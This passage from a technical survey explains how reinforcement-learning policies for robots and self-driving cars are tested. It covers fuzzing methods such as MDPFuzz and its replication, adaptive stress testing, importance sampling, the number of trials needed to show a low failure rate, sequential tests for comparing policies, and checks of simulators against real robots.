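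Pang and colleagues count a crash as a fault only if the starting situation was solvable, meaning that an optimal policy could have avoided the crash. They try to generate only solvable situations. For example, their simulated car starts at rest, and their two-legged robot always has flat ground between obstacles. Such precautions require knowledge of each environment. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* applied their search method to four simple Atari-style games and gave the failed cases to 15 strong policies. In one game, 89% of the cases were passed by at least one policy, but in another only 38% were. The remaining cases may have been impossible, or just too hard for all 15 policies.

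A practical way to show that a case is solvable is to have a second policy solve it. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, count a crash only if a separately trained policy completes the same task. This discards any case that both policies fail, including those that reveal a real weakness they share. If neither policy learned to give way to wheelchairs, for instance, the check would discard the resulting crashes, which engineers need to see. The second policy may also pass by chance. In the driving simulator CARLA, testers cannot fully control which way other cars turn at junctions, so the second policy may have met easier traffic.

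Metamorphic testing compares two related runs instead of judging one. The tester states a relation that should hold between them. For example, removing an obstacle makes a task easier, so it should not turn a success into a failure. In 2022, Hasan Ferit Eniser and colleagues used this idea to build a test oracle for policies. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) cites the Eniser group's finding that an agent can succeed at a difficult task and fail at an easier one.

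Suppose the parcel robot gets past three boxes in a corridor, but hits the second box after a tester removes the third. The route from the first run is still open, so the robot could have avoided the collision by taking it again. The tester can establish this without running a second policy or knowing the best route.

The argument depends on the second case being easier. Removing a box may encourage people to walk faster, which could make the old route unsafe. The comparison is also weaker if the policy succeeded in the harder case by luck. A policy that fails both cases satisfies the relation, so *Gimitest* describes such relations as necessary but not sufficient for correct behaviour. It also warns that many relations are too trivial or too loose to reveal faults.

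**Bounds from a planner.** Marcel Steinmetz and colleagues, also in 2022, tested policies for planning problems by looking for states from which the policy does worse than it could have. Finding the best plan may take too long, but planning heuristics, which are quick estimates of the remaining cost, can sometimes settle the matter. Let $U(s)$ be an upper bound on the lowest possible cost from state $s$, such as the cost of any plan already found. Let $L(s')$ be a lower bound on the cost from the state $s'$ that follows action $a$. If

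$$U(s) < \text{cost}(a) + L(s'),$$

then $a$ was a mistake, because even the best continuation costs more than a known alternative.

For example, a robot at a junction could turn right and follow a known 20-metre route to its destination. Instead, it turns left and drives 6 metres to the next junction, which is 18 metres from the destination in a straight line. Whatever it does next, it will travel at least $6 + 18 = 24$ metres, which is at least 4 metres more than the known route. This identifies the left turn as a wrong decision, which a collision check cannot do. However, the method needs a trustworthy model of the actions and their costs, and if its bounds are loose, it cannot determine whether many decisions were wrong.

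### Successful runs with poor decisions

A robot can also complete its task inefficiently. In *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) used metamorphic relations to find such runs. They tested four trained planners that control a robot in simulated homes and receive instructions such as "navigate to a basketball".

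Each of their four relations makes a change that should not allow a shorter run:

- The robot heads for a different object for the first quarter of the run, then returns to its original goal.
- A different action replaces the planned one halfway through, and the robot continues from there.
- The robot's camera has a narrower field of view.
- The furniture materials or the lighting change.

In one case the robot took 367 steps to find a toilet. When Wu and colleagues gave it an intermediate goal first, it took 113. The second route would also have satisfied the original instruction, so the first was not the shortest. In another case, changing the lighting reduced a search for a bed from 149 steps to 44, apparently because the bed stood out better from its background.

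On average, 31.9% of the tests produced a shorter run after the change. Changing an action did so least often, in 16% to 25% of tests across the four planners. Adding a temporary goal did so in 24% to 50% of tests, with the highest rate for a planner that received perfect object detection from the simulator.

A shorter run proves that the original was inefficient in hindsight, but it does not always prove that the decision was bad. The robot has to find an object, such as a toilet, without knowing where it is. If it looks in the more likely room first and the toilet is in the other, a detour can shorten the run by luck. Section 3 argued that a fair test judges a decision by the information available at the time, and comparing route lengths does not do that. If a planner's choices are partly random, repeating the same task will also often produce a shorter run. Testers need to know how often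 that happens before they can interpret the 31.9%.

The change in lighting is stronger evidence of a fault, but the robot may have failed to recognise the bed. Engineers therefore still have to check its belief state before attributing the fault to the planner.

### How MDPFuzz searches

Fuzzing tests software by running it on many slightly altered inputs and keeping those that seem promising. MDPFuzz, by Pang and colleagues, applies fuzzing to policies by altering the starting situation, such as the positions of all the cars. It doesn't alter later states because that could create impossible events, such as a car jumping sideways.

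MDPFuzz counts harmful outcomes such as collisions and falls, and ignores isolated odd decisions, because a well-trained policy often recovers from a wrong action. Pang and colleagues justified this choice with 1,000 ten-second runs of a driving policy, in which they forced the steering fully left or right at random moments. Doing so in 1% of the frames caused no collisions, and even when they overrode half of all steering decisions, only 11.5% of the runs ended in a collision.

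The search first builds a pool of random starting situations. For each one, it measures sensitivity, or how much a small change $\Delta$ in the start alters the total reward:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{|r - r_\Delta|}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

Suppose moving a person by 0.1 metres changes a robot's reward from 10 to −50. The sensitivity is 600. If the same change in another corridor reduces the reward only to 9.8, the sensitivity is 2. The program then repeats these steps until its time runs out:

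1. It picks a start from the pool, with a probability proportional to sensitivity. The first corridor is therefore 300 times as likely to come up as the second.
2. It adds small random changes and checks that the new situation is valid.
3. It runs the policy from there.
4. If the run ends in a crash, it saves the start as a failure.
5. Otherwise, it adds the new start to the pool if the reward was lower than before or the run was unlike earlier ones.

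The last test is a form of state coverage. MDPFuzz estimates how typical a run $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_M$ is by combining the density of its first state with the density of each later state given the one before:

$$p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{M-1}\frac{p(s_t,s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}.$$

A low value means the run is unusual. The estimates come from two statistical models that the program updates during the search. In one test, comparing a new run with 1,000 stored runs one by one took 54 seconds, while using the models took a quarter of a second, regardless of how many runs came before.

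Pang and colleagues tested five policies for 12 hours each and found an average of more than 80 crashes per policy. They reported that the search found far fewer crashes when they switched off its guidance towards unusual runs. This seemed to show that coverage was a good guide for a search, even though it is a weak measure of thoroughness.

### A replication and a larger comparison

In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) found serious bugs in the original MDPFuzz code. In a game where several agents have to avoid each other, the program stored the final state of each run instead of the initial state, so later tests began with agents that had already collided or finished. In the same game, the program calculated small changes for the sensitivity measure but never applied them. In the two-legged walking task, about a fifth of the attempts to change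 the initial state left it unchanged.

Mazouni and Gotlieb first repaired the original code. The search without coverage guidance then found more faults in three of the four tasks, while coverage guidance still helped in CARLA. They next rewrote the method from its published description and tried it on seven tasks, with 5,000 tests per run. The search without coverage guidance found at least as many faults on every task, including 175% more on ACAS Xu, the aircraft networks from section 4, and 33% more on CARLA.

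Both versions ran the same number of tests in the second experiment, so speed alone does not explain the difference. One plausible explanation is that coverage guidance fills the pool with unusual but harmless situations. Calculating coverage also more than doubled the total running time in most tasks. Trying 20 combinations of settings did not make coverage guidance worthwhile.

The ACAS Xu results varied widely between repetitions, and the CARLA result comes from only three, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The replication still removes the main evidence for coverage guidance in MDPFuzz. Both versions beat random testing in six of the seven tasks, so it does not discredit fuzzing in general.

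Kang and colleagues then compared five search methods with random testing. They gave each method 12 hours, repeated every experiment five times and used an updated version of MDPFuzz in response to the replication. The three environments were MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill; BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot on rough ground; and CARLA. The averages for the two harder environments were:

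| Method | BipedalWalker tests | BipedalWalker crashes | CARLA tests | CARLA crashes | Groups of similar CARLA crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 2,377 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 1,909 | 291 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 2,217 | 140 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 2,380 | 188 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 2,067 | 77 | 8.4 |
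| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 2,175 | 195 | 4.2 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in every environment, though on MountainCar it found only 5,861 to random testing's 5,731. Random testing came second on BipedalWalker because it spends no time choosing tests, while several more elaborate methods didn't find enough extra failures to make up for the time their calculations took. CureFuzz, which looks for novel situations, found exactly 1,000 crashes in each BipedalWalker experiment, the same as the number of starting situations it received. It probably stopped using each starting situation after one crash, since Kang and colleagues report that it discards them aggressively and runs out early.

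The ranking changes if a team can run only a limited number of tests, as on a real robot. QDFuzz, which searches for failures with different kinds of behaviour, found a crash in 5.6% of its BipedalWalker tests, compared with 3.3% for MDPFuzz and 1.8% for random testing. A team limited to 1,000 runs might therefore prefer QDFuzz, even though it found fewer crashes in total over 12 hours.

The crash counts also overstate how many different problems the methods found. Kang and colleagues treat two crashes as distinct if their starts or paths differ, so the same mistake can count thousands of times. When they grouped the CARLA crashes by the car's path, those from MDPFuzz fell into only two groups. Random testing found about half as many crashes but covered six groups, and G-Model, which generates unusual situations with a trained model, covered ten. MDPFuzz's CARLA total also varied between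 repetitions, with a standard deviation of 55% of the mean.

The methods found crashes in almost entirely different starting situations. If one method stops finding new crashes, that is therefore weak evidence that none remain, and running two different methods is likely to be more informative than running one for twice as long.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, whereas fuzzers often find strange ones, such as a crash that requires six unlikely events in a row. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 to test prototypes of ACAS X, the airliner system from section 4.

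The method treats the test itself as an MDP. At each step an adversary chooses a disturbance $x_t$, such as a sensor error or a pilot's manoeuvre, and the policy under test responds. The tester supplies a probability for every disturbance. The adversary then tries to maximise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t)$$

over sequences that end in a failure. When the disturbances are independent, this sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so the highest score belongs to the most likely one. Runs that end safely receive a large penalty, which is smaller if the aircraft came close to each other. This helps the adversary make progress before it has found a single collision.

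Suppose a parcel robot will hit someone after either one large sensor error, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000, or three small errors in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The three small errors together have a probability of 1 in 1,000. With natural logarithms, the large error scores about −9.2 and the three small ones about −6.9, so the adversary selects the small errors. A fuzzer that ignores probabilities would not favor either.

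Each search can use reinforcement learning or a tree search over possible disturbances. A later version searches for encounters in which one system fails and another does not, so engineers can look for situations that a new release handles worse than the previous one.

The result depends on the tester's probabilities. If small sensor errors tend to occur together, because of a dirty lens for example, treating them as independent makes the sequence look much rarer than it is. Even if the tester's model is correct, 1 in 1,000 is only the minimum average failure rate for such runs, because other sequences may also lead to a collision.

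### Finding failures with fewer runs

Good policies fail rarely, so finding their failures takes a lot of testing. Three methods from 2025 and 2026 reduce this work by reusing tests, using human knowledge of what is difficult, or predicting failures before running the simulator.

*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* selects cases that trouble many policies, not just the one under test. For a set of $m$ policies, the difficulty of a case is the share that fail it, provided at least one passes:

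$$\text{difficulty} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{number of failures}}{m} & \text{if at least one policy passes,}\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A case that 14 of 15 policies fail scores 0.93, but one that all 15 fail scores zero, because it may be impossible to pass. The method also sorts cases by the behaviour they produce and keeps the hardest of each type, so the suite doesn't fill up with near copies.

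Test cases that make one policy fail often do not make others fail. In the game Breakout, cases that MDPFuzz found with one policy caused only 23.5% of other strong policies to fail. Selecting cases with 15 policies raised this figure by about 17 percentage points. A reusable suite could help a team that retrains often, since a small update can change many of a policy's choices, as section 1 showed. But once developers choose policies by their results on the suite, a good result is weaker evidence of how a policy will perform in other situations.

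MDPFuzz uses falling rewards to move towards a failure. Lin and colleagues address the difficulty that a well-trained policy may get nearly the same reward everywhere. In a common task in which a cart balances a pole, every successful run earns exactly 500 points, so the reward can't be used to tell which runs nearly failed.

Their method, Prior Random Testing, relies on the tester's knowledge instead. It first tries the values that look most difficult, such as a pole that starts with a large tilt, and then fills the largest gaps between earlier tests. If a quantity ranges from 0 to 1 and the earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the next test uses 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest earlier test, and the one after uses 0.5. Spreading the tests out is a precaution, because Eniser and colleagues found that policies sometimes fail easy cases.

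Lin and colleagues tried this on four policies that had failed between 56 and 226 of 100,000 random tests. The average number of tests before the first failure was:

| Task | Prior Random Testing | Random testing | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 63 | 492 | 2,341 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 70 | 533 | 616 |
| Driving up a hill | 444 | 2,177 | 96 |
| Walking as a humanoid | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 |

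MDPFuzz did best on the hill task, but its figure leaves out 2,000 preparatory runs. The new method found the first failure sooner than random testing in all four tasks. However, each of these tasks has an obvious difficult region. In a busy office, it is much less clear whether a narrow corridor, a group of people or a glass door is hardest for a particular policy, and a wrong guess would reduce the method's advantage over random testing.

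*DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model, a network trained on records from the policy's own training to predict how a situation will develop. Given a new starting situation, the model predicts the policy's action, the next state, and the chances that the run ends there and that it ends in failure. It then repeats this from the predicted state. The method combines several such predicted runs into a score and sends only the most suspicious situations to the real simulator.

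Xu and colleagues gave each method 50 simulator runs. The best version of DreamTest, which averages ten world models, found 14.5 new failures in a parking task, 21.5 for a humanoid robot and 12.2 for a small self-driving car. The best results from other prediction models were 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, though the difference for the humanoid could be due to chance. Training one world model took between 20 minutes and an hour, so the method makes most sense when each simulator run is slow or a test uses real equipment.

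The predicted paths drift from the real ones, but this does limited harm because the simulator checks every reported failure. Missed failures are a greater concern, since a situation with a low score never reaches the simulator. The score is useful only for ranking because Xu and colleagues gave failures extra weight during training, so a score of 0.3 does not mean a 30% chance of failure.

Xu and colleagues also corrected two problems in how earlier studies counted failures. First, training records include failures from when the policy was less skilled. When they reran recorded situations for the small car with the final policy, 10% of the results changed. Second, some searches start from known failures and may find them again. In one experiment with the small car, an average of 36.8 of the 50 runs failed, but 33 of those were exact repeats from the training records and only 3.8 were new.

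### Why a failure count is not a failure rate

A search deliberately spends its runs where the policy looks weak, so the share that fail depends on the search as well as the policy. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the policy fails in situation $x$, $p(x)$ the frequency of that situation in use, and $q(x)$ its frequency in the search. Then

$$\text{failure rate in use} = \sum_x p(x)f(x), \qquad \text{share of failed tests} = \sum_x q(x)f(x).$$

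Suppose a robot crashes in half of its runs on wet floors and in one in 1,000 on dry floors. If the floor is wet 1% of the time, the failure rate in use is about 0.6%. A search that spends 90% of its runs on wet floors would record failures in about 45% of all its runs. That rate is correct for the search's mix of floors, but it does not estimate the failure rate in use.

The experiments show the same effect. Kang and colleagues' driving policy crashed in 6.6% of random tests and in 15.2% of the tests that MDPFuzz chose. In the parking task, the policy failed in 1.4% of the situations that Xu and colleagues reran from its training records, but 29% of the situations in DreamTest's best selection were new failures. Even the random-test figures do not measure how often the policies would fail in use, because the tester decides which situations the simulator generates and how often. Estimating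 that rate requires tests that represent actual use, or a known way to reweight the tests to match it.

A search that finds no failures does not establish a low failure rate either, because it may have covered the wrong cases, as the small overlap between methods suggests. A search can establish that a particular failure exists, and engineers can then replay that failure, find its cause and add it to their regular tests.

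Failure counts can mislead engineers about whether a repair worked. Pang and colleagues retrained the ACAS Xu networks on crashes that MDPFuzz had found, and a second 12-hour search with MDPFuzz found 29 crashes, down from 139. The drop is encouraging, but the networks may mainly have learned to handle the situations MDPFuzz tends to find.

Kang and colleagues checked for this by testing each repaired BipedalWalker policy with all six methods. After the policy was retrained on QDFuzz's crashes, QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer crashes than before, but MDPFuzz found 30.7% more and random testing found 15.1% more. Retraining on SeqDivFuzz's crashes reduced the count for every method, even though SeqDivFuzz had supplied only 85 crashes, the fewest of any method.

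## Repeated trials and how many are enough

To estimate a failure rate, testers need to draw situations at random from the conditions they expect in use, run the policy in each one and count the failures. A search for failures can't provide this estimate. With too few runs, a result that looks like a pass could easily be due to luck, and measuring rare, serious failures may need more runs than any team could carry out.

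### A delivery vehicle with three requirements

AMLAS-RL, which researchers at the University of York published in July 2025, is a procedure for assuring policies trained by reinforcement learning. It has six stages:

1. Define the component's scope and its safety requirements.
2. Translate those into requirements that the training team can use.
3. Write plans for training, internal tests and verification.
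4. Train the policy and run the internal tests.
5. Have a separate team verify the policy.
6. Integrate it into the full system and test again.

The developers do not see the verification plan, so they can't tune the policy to it.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* demonstrates the procedure on a simulated delivery vehicle that receives 48 range readings and sets the speeds of two wheels. The simulator places the vehicle, its goal, one obstacle and eight unsafe zones at random. A mission ends when the vehicle reaches the goal, hits the obstacle or runs out of energy after 250 timesteps. The vehicle must reach the goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones and collide in at most 10% of missions. The 20-timestep limit came from a HAZOP, which found that a total of about 20 timesteps or more in these zones could put the cargo at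 substantial risk.

The results were:

| | Development tests | Independent tests | Tests started near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 5,000, to estimate probabilities |
| Reached the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average timesteps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collisions | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Collisions accounted for fewer than half of the failures. In the development tests, about 32% of missions must have ended with the vehicle out of energy. Successful missions took only 89 timesteps on average, so the vehicles that ran out had probably got stuck rather than just moved slowly.

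### Do the trials show that the vehicle passes?

The study takes the independent tests and the model checking as agreeing that the vehicle meets its requirements. For the 60% requirement, that conclusion is too strong. If $\hat p$ is the share of successes in $n$ independent trials, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true rate is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}} = 0.608 \pm 0.043,$$

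or 56.5% to 65.1%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of experiments. This one includes values on both sides of 60%, so the trials leave the question open. A vehicle with a true success rate of 59%, which fails the requirement, would still score 60.8% or better in about 22% of such experiments.

If the score stayed at 60.8%, the lower limit would clear 60% after about

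$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645}{0.008}\right)^2 \times 0.608 \times 0.392 \approx 10{,}000$$

trials. The factor is 1.645 here instead of 1.96 because only the lower limit matters. (With 1.96, the answer is about 14,300.) Even 10,000 trials would be a gamble, because a vehicle whose true rate was exactly 60.8% would score below that about half the time. For a 90% chance of passing, the team should plan about 32,000 trials. By contrast, a vehicle with a true rate of 70% would need only about 200 for the same chance. A team this close to the limit will usually do better to improve the policy than to keep testing it.

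The other figures near 60% are not conclusive, because the interval for the development tests runs from 57.2% to 63.2% and AMLAS-RL allows developers to train several candidates and keep the one that tests best. Suppose ten candidates all have a true rate of 58%. After 1,000 trials each, the highest scorer will reach about 60.4% on average, by luck alone. AMLAS-RL also requires fresh trials by a separate team, which remove this bias.

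The model-checking result is probably the same kind of evidence as a success rate from repeated trials. The verification team ran 5,000 trials, used them to estimate how likely the vehicle was to move from one simplified state to another, and had a probabilistic model checker calculate the chance of success. The simplified state includes the remaining energy, which falls by one each timestep and so acts as a clock. If a model of this kind keeps every energy level separate, it exactly reproduces the share of successes in the trials used to build it. In that case, the 60.4% is the success rate from 5,000 more trials, with an interval of about 59.0% to 61.8%.

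The printed formulas also contain a mistake. They define status 2 as a collision and status 3 as reaching the goal, but then require status 2 with a probability of at least 0.6 and status 3 with a probability of at most 0.1. This would require the vehicle to hit the obstacle in most missions and rarely reach the goal. The reported results match the intended meaning, so the mistake may exist only in print. Still, a model checker would not have flagged it, which is a good reason to have someone compare every formula with its requirement.

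The limit of 20 timesteps in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the study reports only averages. If half the missions spent no time in the zones and the other half spent 31 timesteps there, the average would be 15.5, yet half the missions would break the limit. The team needed to report the share of missions that exceeded it.

If the average is above the limit, however, at least one mission must have broken it. The tests started near the obstacle had an average of 23.48, so they revealed a violation that the general averages could not have shown. This is the study's most valuable result, and it came from only 250 trials. It led the York team to recommend returning to the third stage and revising the plans. The same tests are weaker evidence on success, since the success rate of 57.6% in 250 trials has an interval of 51.5% to 63.7%, and the drop from 60.8% could be due to chance.

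The trials solidly support only the collision requirement, and only for obstacles placed uniformly at random. The collision rate of 5.4% in 500 trials gives an interval of roughly 4% to 8%, which is below the 10% limit. If the real obstacle is next to the loading bay, where every mission starts, the relevant trials are those that started near an obstacle, and their interval of about 5% to 12% extends past the limit.

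### When no failures are acceptable

A robot that works around people needs a much lower collision rate than 10%, and its testers may hope to see no collisions at all. If each trial fails with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $p$, testers need enough clean trials to make that chance at most 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

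Showing with 95% confidence that a parcel robot hits someone on fewer than one trip in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trips without a collision. A plan that allows one collision needs about 4,700 trips, and one that allows two needs about 6,300. The team has to choose the plan in advance. If it decides to continue only after seeing a collision, it gives itself extra chances to pass, and the confidence falls below 95%. If it repairs the policy after a collision, it has to restart the count at zero because the repaired policy is a new one.

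Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports, their benchmark was the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as a trial gives

$$n \approx \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. That would show only that the cars are no worse than the benchmark. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, which at the same rate means 8.8 billion miles.

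Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show, before release, that self-driving cars cause acceptably few deaths and injuries. Their arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it applies to only one way of gathering evidence. Minor collisions are far more common than deaths, so a team can measure their rate in far fewer miles, but it must then argue that fewer minor collisions mean fewer deaths. The calculation also assumes that the software, roads and weather stay much the same throughout. Over twelve years of testing, a manufacturer would update the software many times, and miles driven with an old version are relevant to a new one only to the extent that the two are similar.

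### Oversampling rare situations

In a simulator, testers can make dangerous situations common and then correct for having done so. The method is called importance sampling. With $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ again the frequencies of situation $x$ in use and in the tests, each failure counts with weight $p(x)/q(x)$, so the estimated failure rate from $n$ tests is

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,F_i,$$

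where $F_i$ is 1 if test $i$ fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose someone steps out onto a wet floor just ahead of a parcel robot on one trip in 10,000, and the robot then hits them half the time. If it never collides otherwise, its collision rate is one in 20,000 trips. Testers who make this situation occur in half of 1,000 simulated trips will see about 250 collisions. Each one has the weight $0.0001/0.5 = 1/5{,}000$, so the estimate is

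$$\frac{250}{5{,}000 \times 1{,}000} = \frac{1}{20{,}000},$$

which is correct. Its standard error is about 5.5% of the estimate. Ordinary random testing would need about 6.7 million trips to be as precise.

This saving depends on knowing where the failures are. The search in section 5 does 90% of its runs on wet floors, where the robot crashes half the time, and the rest on dry floors, where it crashes once in 1,000 runs. The true crash rate in use is about 0.6%. In 1,000 runs, the search will probably produce about 450 crashes on wet floors and none in its 100 dry runs, which gives an estimate of 0.5%. About one search in ten will include a dry crash, which has a weight of 9.9 and raises the estimate to about 1.5%. The method is correct on average over many searches, but a team usually runs only one.

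One remedy is to include some ordinary tests. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to predict which situations will cause failures. With probability $\epsilon$, the program tests a situation drawn at random from normal use. Otherwise it keeps drawing until it finds one that the network predicts is dangerous. Because $q(x)$ never falls below $\epsilon\,p(x)$, no failure can have a weight above $1/\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, for example, the largest possible weight is 5.

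Yang and colleagues point out that this rule covers every kind of failure with probability one, which is true if testing goes on forever. In a limited test, a kind of failure that the network misses will turn up only as often as the random share of the tests allows. The network is also hard to train, because successes can outnumber failures by more than a million to one. They therefore train it on equal numbers of each. They also update it with results from the system under test, because failures of one driving policy may not predict those of another.

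This work continues a line of research that became widely known in 2023, when Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues published in *Nature* a faster way to test self-driving cars. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, using only the critical parts of each training run, and then weighted the test results to estimate the crash rate in normal traffic. The method reportedly made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also used it to test a real car on test tracks, with simulated traffic around the car.

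All these methods require $p(x)$, the frequency of each situation in use. If someone steps onto the wet floor on one trip in 1,000 instead of the assumed one in 10,000, the estimate above is ten times too low, and running more simulations will not reveal the error.

### Comparing two policies on real robots

Teams often want to know whether a new policy is better than the old one. Testing this on real robots is slow because someone has to reset the scene after every attempt, and studies commonly use between 10 and 60 trials per policy. If a team runs 20 trials, looks at the result and adds more when it is unclear, each extra look increases the risk of mistaking a chance difference for a real one. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate when applied once has a rate of about 14% if the team applies it five times as the data come in.

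Sequential tests allow for these repeated looks. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, introduced one called STEP for tasks that either succeed or fail. The team sets a maximum number of trials and an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance. STEP then calculates, for every possible pair of success counts after every trial, whether the evidence is strong enough to stop. It spreads the permitted false-alarm risk evenly over the trials. Results on real robots, with a 5% limit on false alarms, were:

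| Comparison | Success rates | Trials per policy before STEP decided |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, after less or more training | 56% and 92% | 19 to 23 |
| Cleaning up a spill, with familiar or unfamiliar objects | 28% and 80% | 8 to 13 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with two mixes of clutter | 59% and 68% | No decision after 100 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with two different policies | 68% and 76% | No decision after 100 |

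The ranges come from running the calculation with different maximum numbers of trials. For the towel and the spill, more than half of the 50 trials per policy were unnecessary. The carrot results are a reason for caution about published comparisons, because a gap of eight percentage points after 100 trials per policy could easily be chance. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +20 points. If the number of trials is fixed in advance, an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size requires roughly 400 trials per policy.

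Counting only successes also throws away information. If one robot stops just before the end of a task and another never moves, both have failed. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, therefore developed N-SCORE, which accepts any score from 0 to 1. It starts with $X_0 = 1$ and updates this number after each pair of trials:

$$X_{n+1} = X_n\,\bigl(1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\bigr).$$

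Here $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the scores of the new and the old policy, and $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen before each pair. The new policy is judged better once $X$ reaches 20, which gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. If $\xi$ is always 0.5, a pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies $X$ by 1.5, and one in which only the old policy succeeds halves it. Eight wins in a row for the new policy raise $X$ to 25.6, which is past the threshold.

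The reasoning is the same as for the gambler with one penny in section 4. If the new policy is no better, $X$ does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, no matter how often the team checks it.

On five simulated tasks with a budget of 2,000 runs, STEP needed 1,280 runs using only success and failure, while N-SCORE needed 598 using partial credit. On five real-robot tasks with a budget of 500 runs, STEP needed 376 and N-SCORE needed 286. Most of this saving came from using partial credit. An older sequential test that used the same partial credit needed only 260 runs on the real robots.

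Average partial credit doesn't measure how often a policy finishes the task. A policy that always completes 80% of a task but never finishes scores higher on average than one that finishes 70% of the time and otherwise does nothing, though a customer waiting for parcels would want the second. The guarantee also requires independent trials under stable conditions. If the team tests the old policy in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, a change in the light could determine which one scores better, so it is safer to mix their trials in random order.

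The false-alarm rate is also easy to misread. The method in *Beyond Binary Success* limits the probability that the test declares a new policy better when it is not, but the paper's theorem states this as the probability that the new policy is no better, given that the test has declared it better. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 design changes, of which 100 help, using a test that detects 80% of real improvements and has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. It will announce 80 real improvements and up to 45 false ones, so as many as 36% of its announcements will be wrong.

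### Checking a simulator against the real robot

Most of the trials described above took place in simulation, and they count as evidence about a real system only if the simulator is accurate enough for the purpose. Testers usually check this by running several policies in both settings and comparing the scores. Correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together. Mean maximum rank violation measures how large the ranking mistakes are in terms of real-world scores. For each policy, testers find the largest real-world gap between it and any policy that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it, then average these gaps over all policies (*SimFoundry*, 2026). If three policies really score 80%, 60% and 55% and the simulator swaps the last two, the gaps are 0, 5 and 5 points, and the average is 3.3.

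*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with a real robot arm, using five policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The simulators' average rank correlations with the real robot were 0.40, 0.575 and 0.70. How well a simulator predicts real rankings can depend on the kind of robustness being tested. One simulator reproduced the real ranking perfectly when the wording of the instructions varied, but had a correlation of zero when the lighting and image quality varied.

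Five policies are very few for such a comparison. A simulator that ranked them at random would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The real ranking was also uncertain, because the robot made only five attempts for each combination of policy, task and type of change. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) also used five policies and found a Kendall's τ of 0.60, meaning the simulator put eight of the ten pairs in the right order. Keeping only test conditions that a reference policy could solve did not improve the agreement. More trials did improve agreement with a real-world leaderboard in *RoboWorld* (2026), which used a neural network trained to predict camera images as the simulator for eight policies.

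A simulator can rank policies correctly and still get their success rates wrong. In *DREAM* (2026), a simulator built from a reconstruction of the real scene ranked three types of policy correctly on two tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but its success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low in all but one case. Errors of that size don't matter to a team choosing the best policy, but they would decide whether a policy met a requirement like the delivery vehicle's 60%.

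A team can correct such an error by running some of the simulated situations on the real robot as well. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, add the average difference between real and simulated scores to the simulated average:

$$\hat\mu = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j}_{\text{all simulated runs}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)}_{\text{correction from paired runs}},$$

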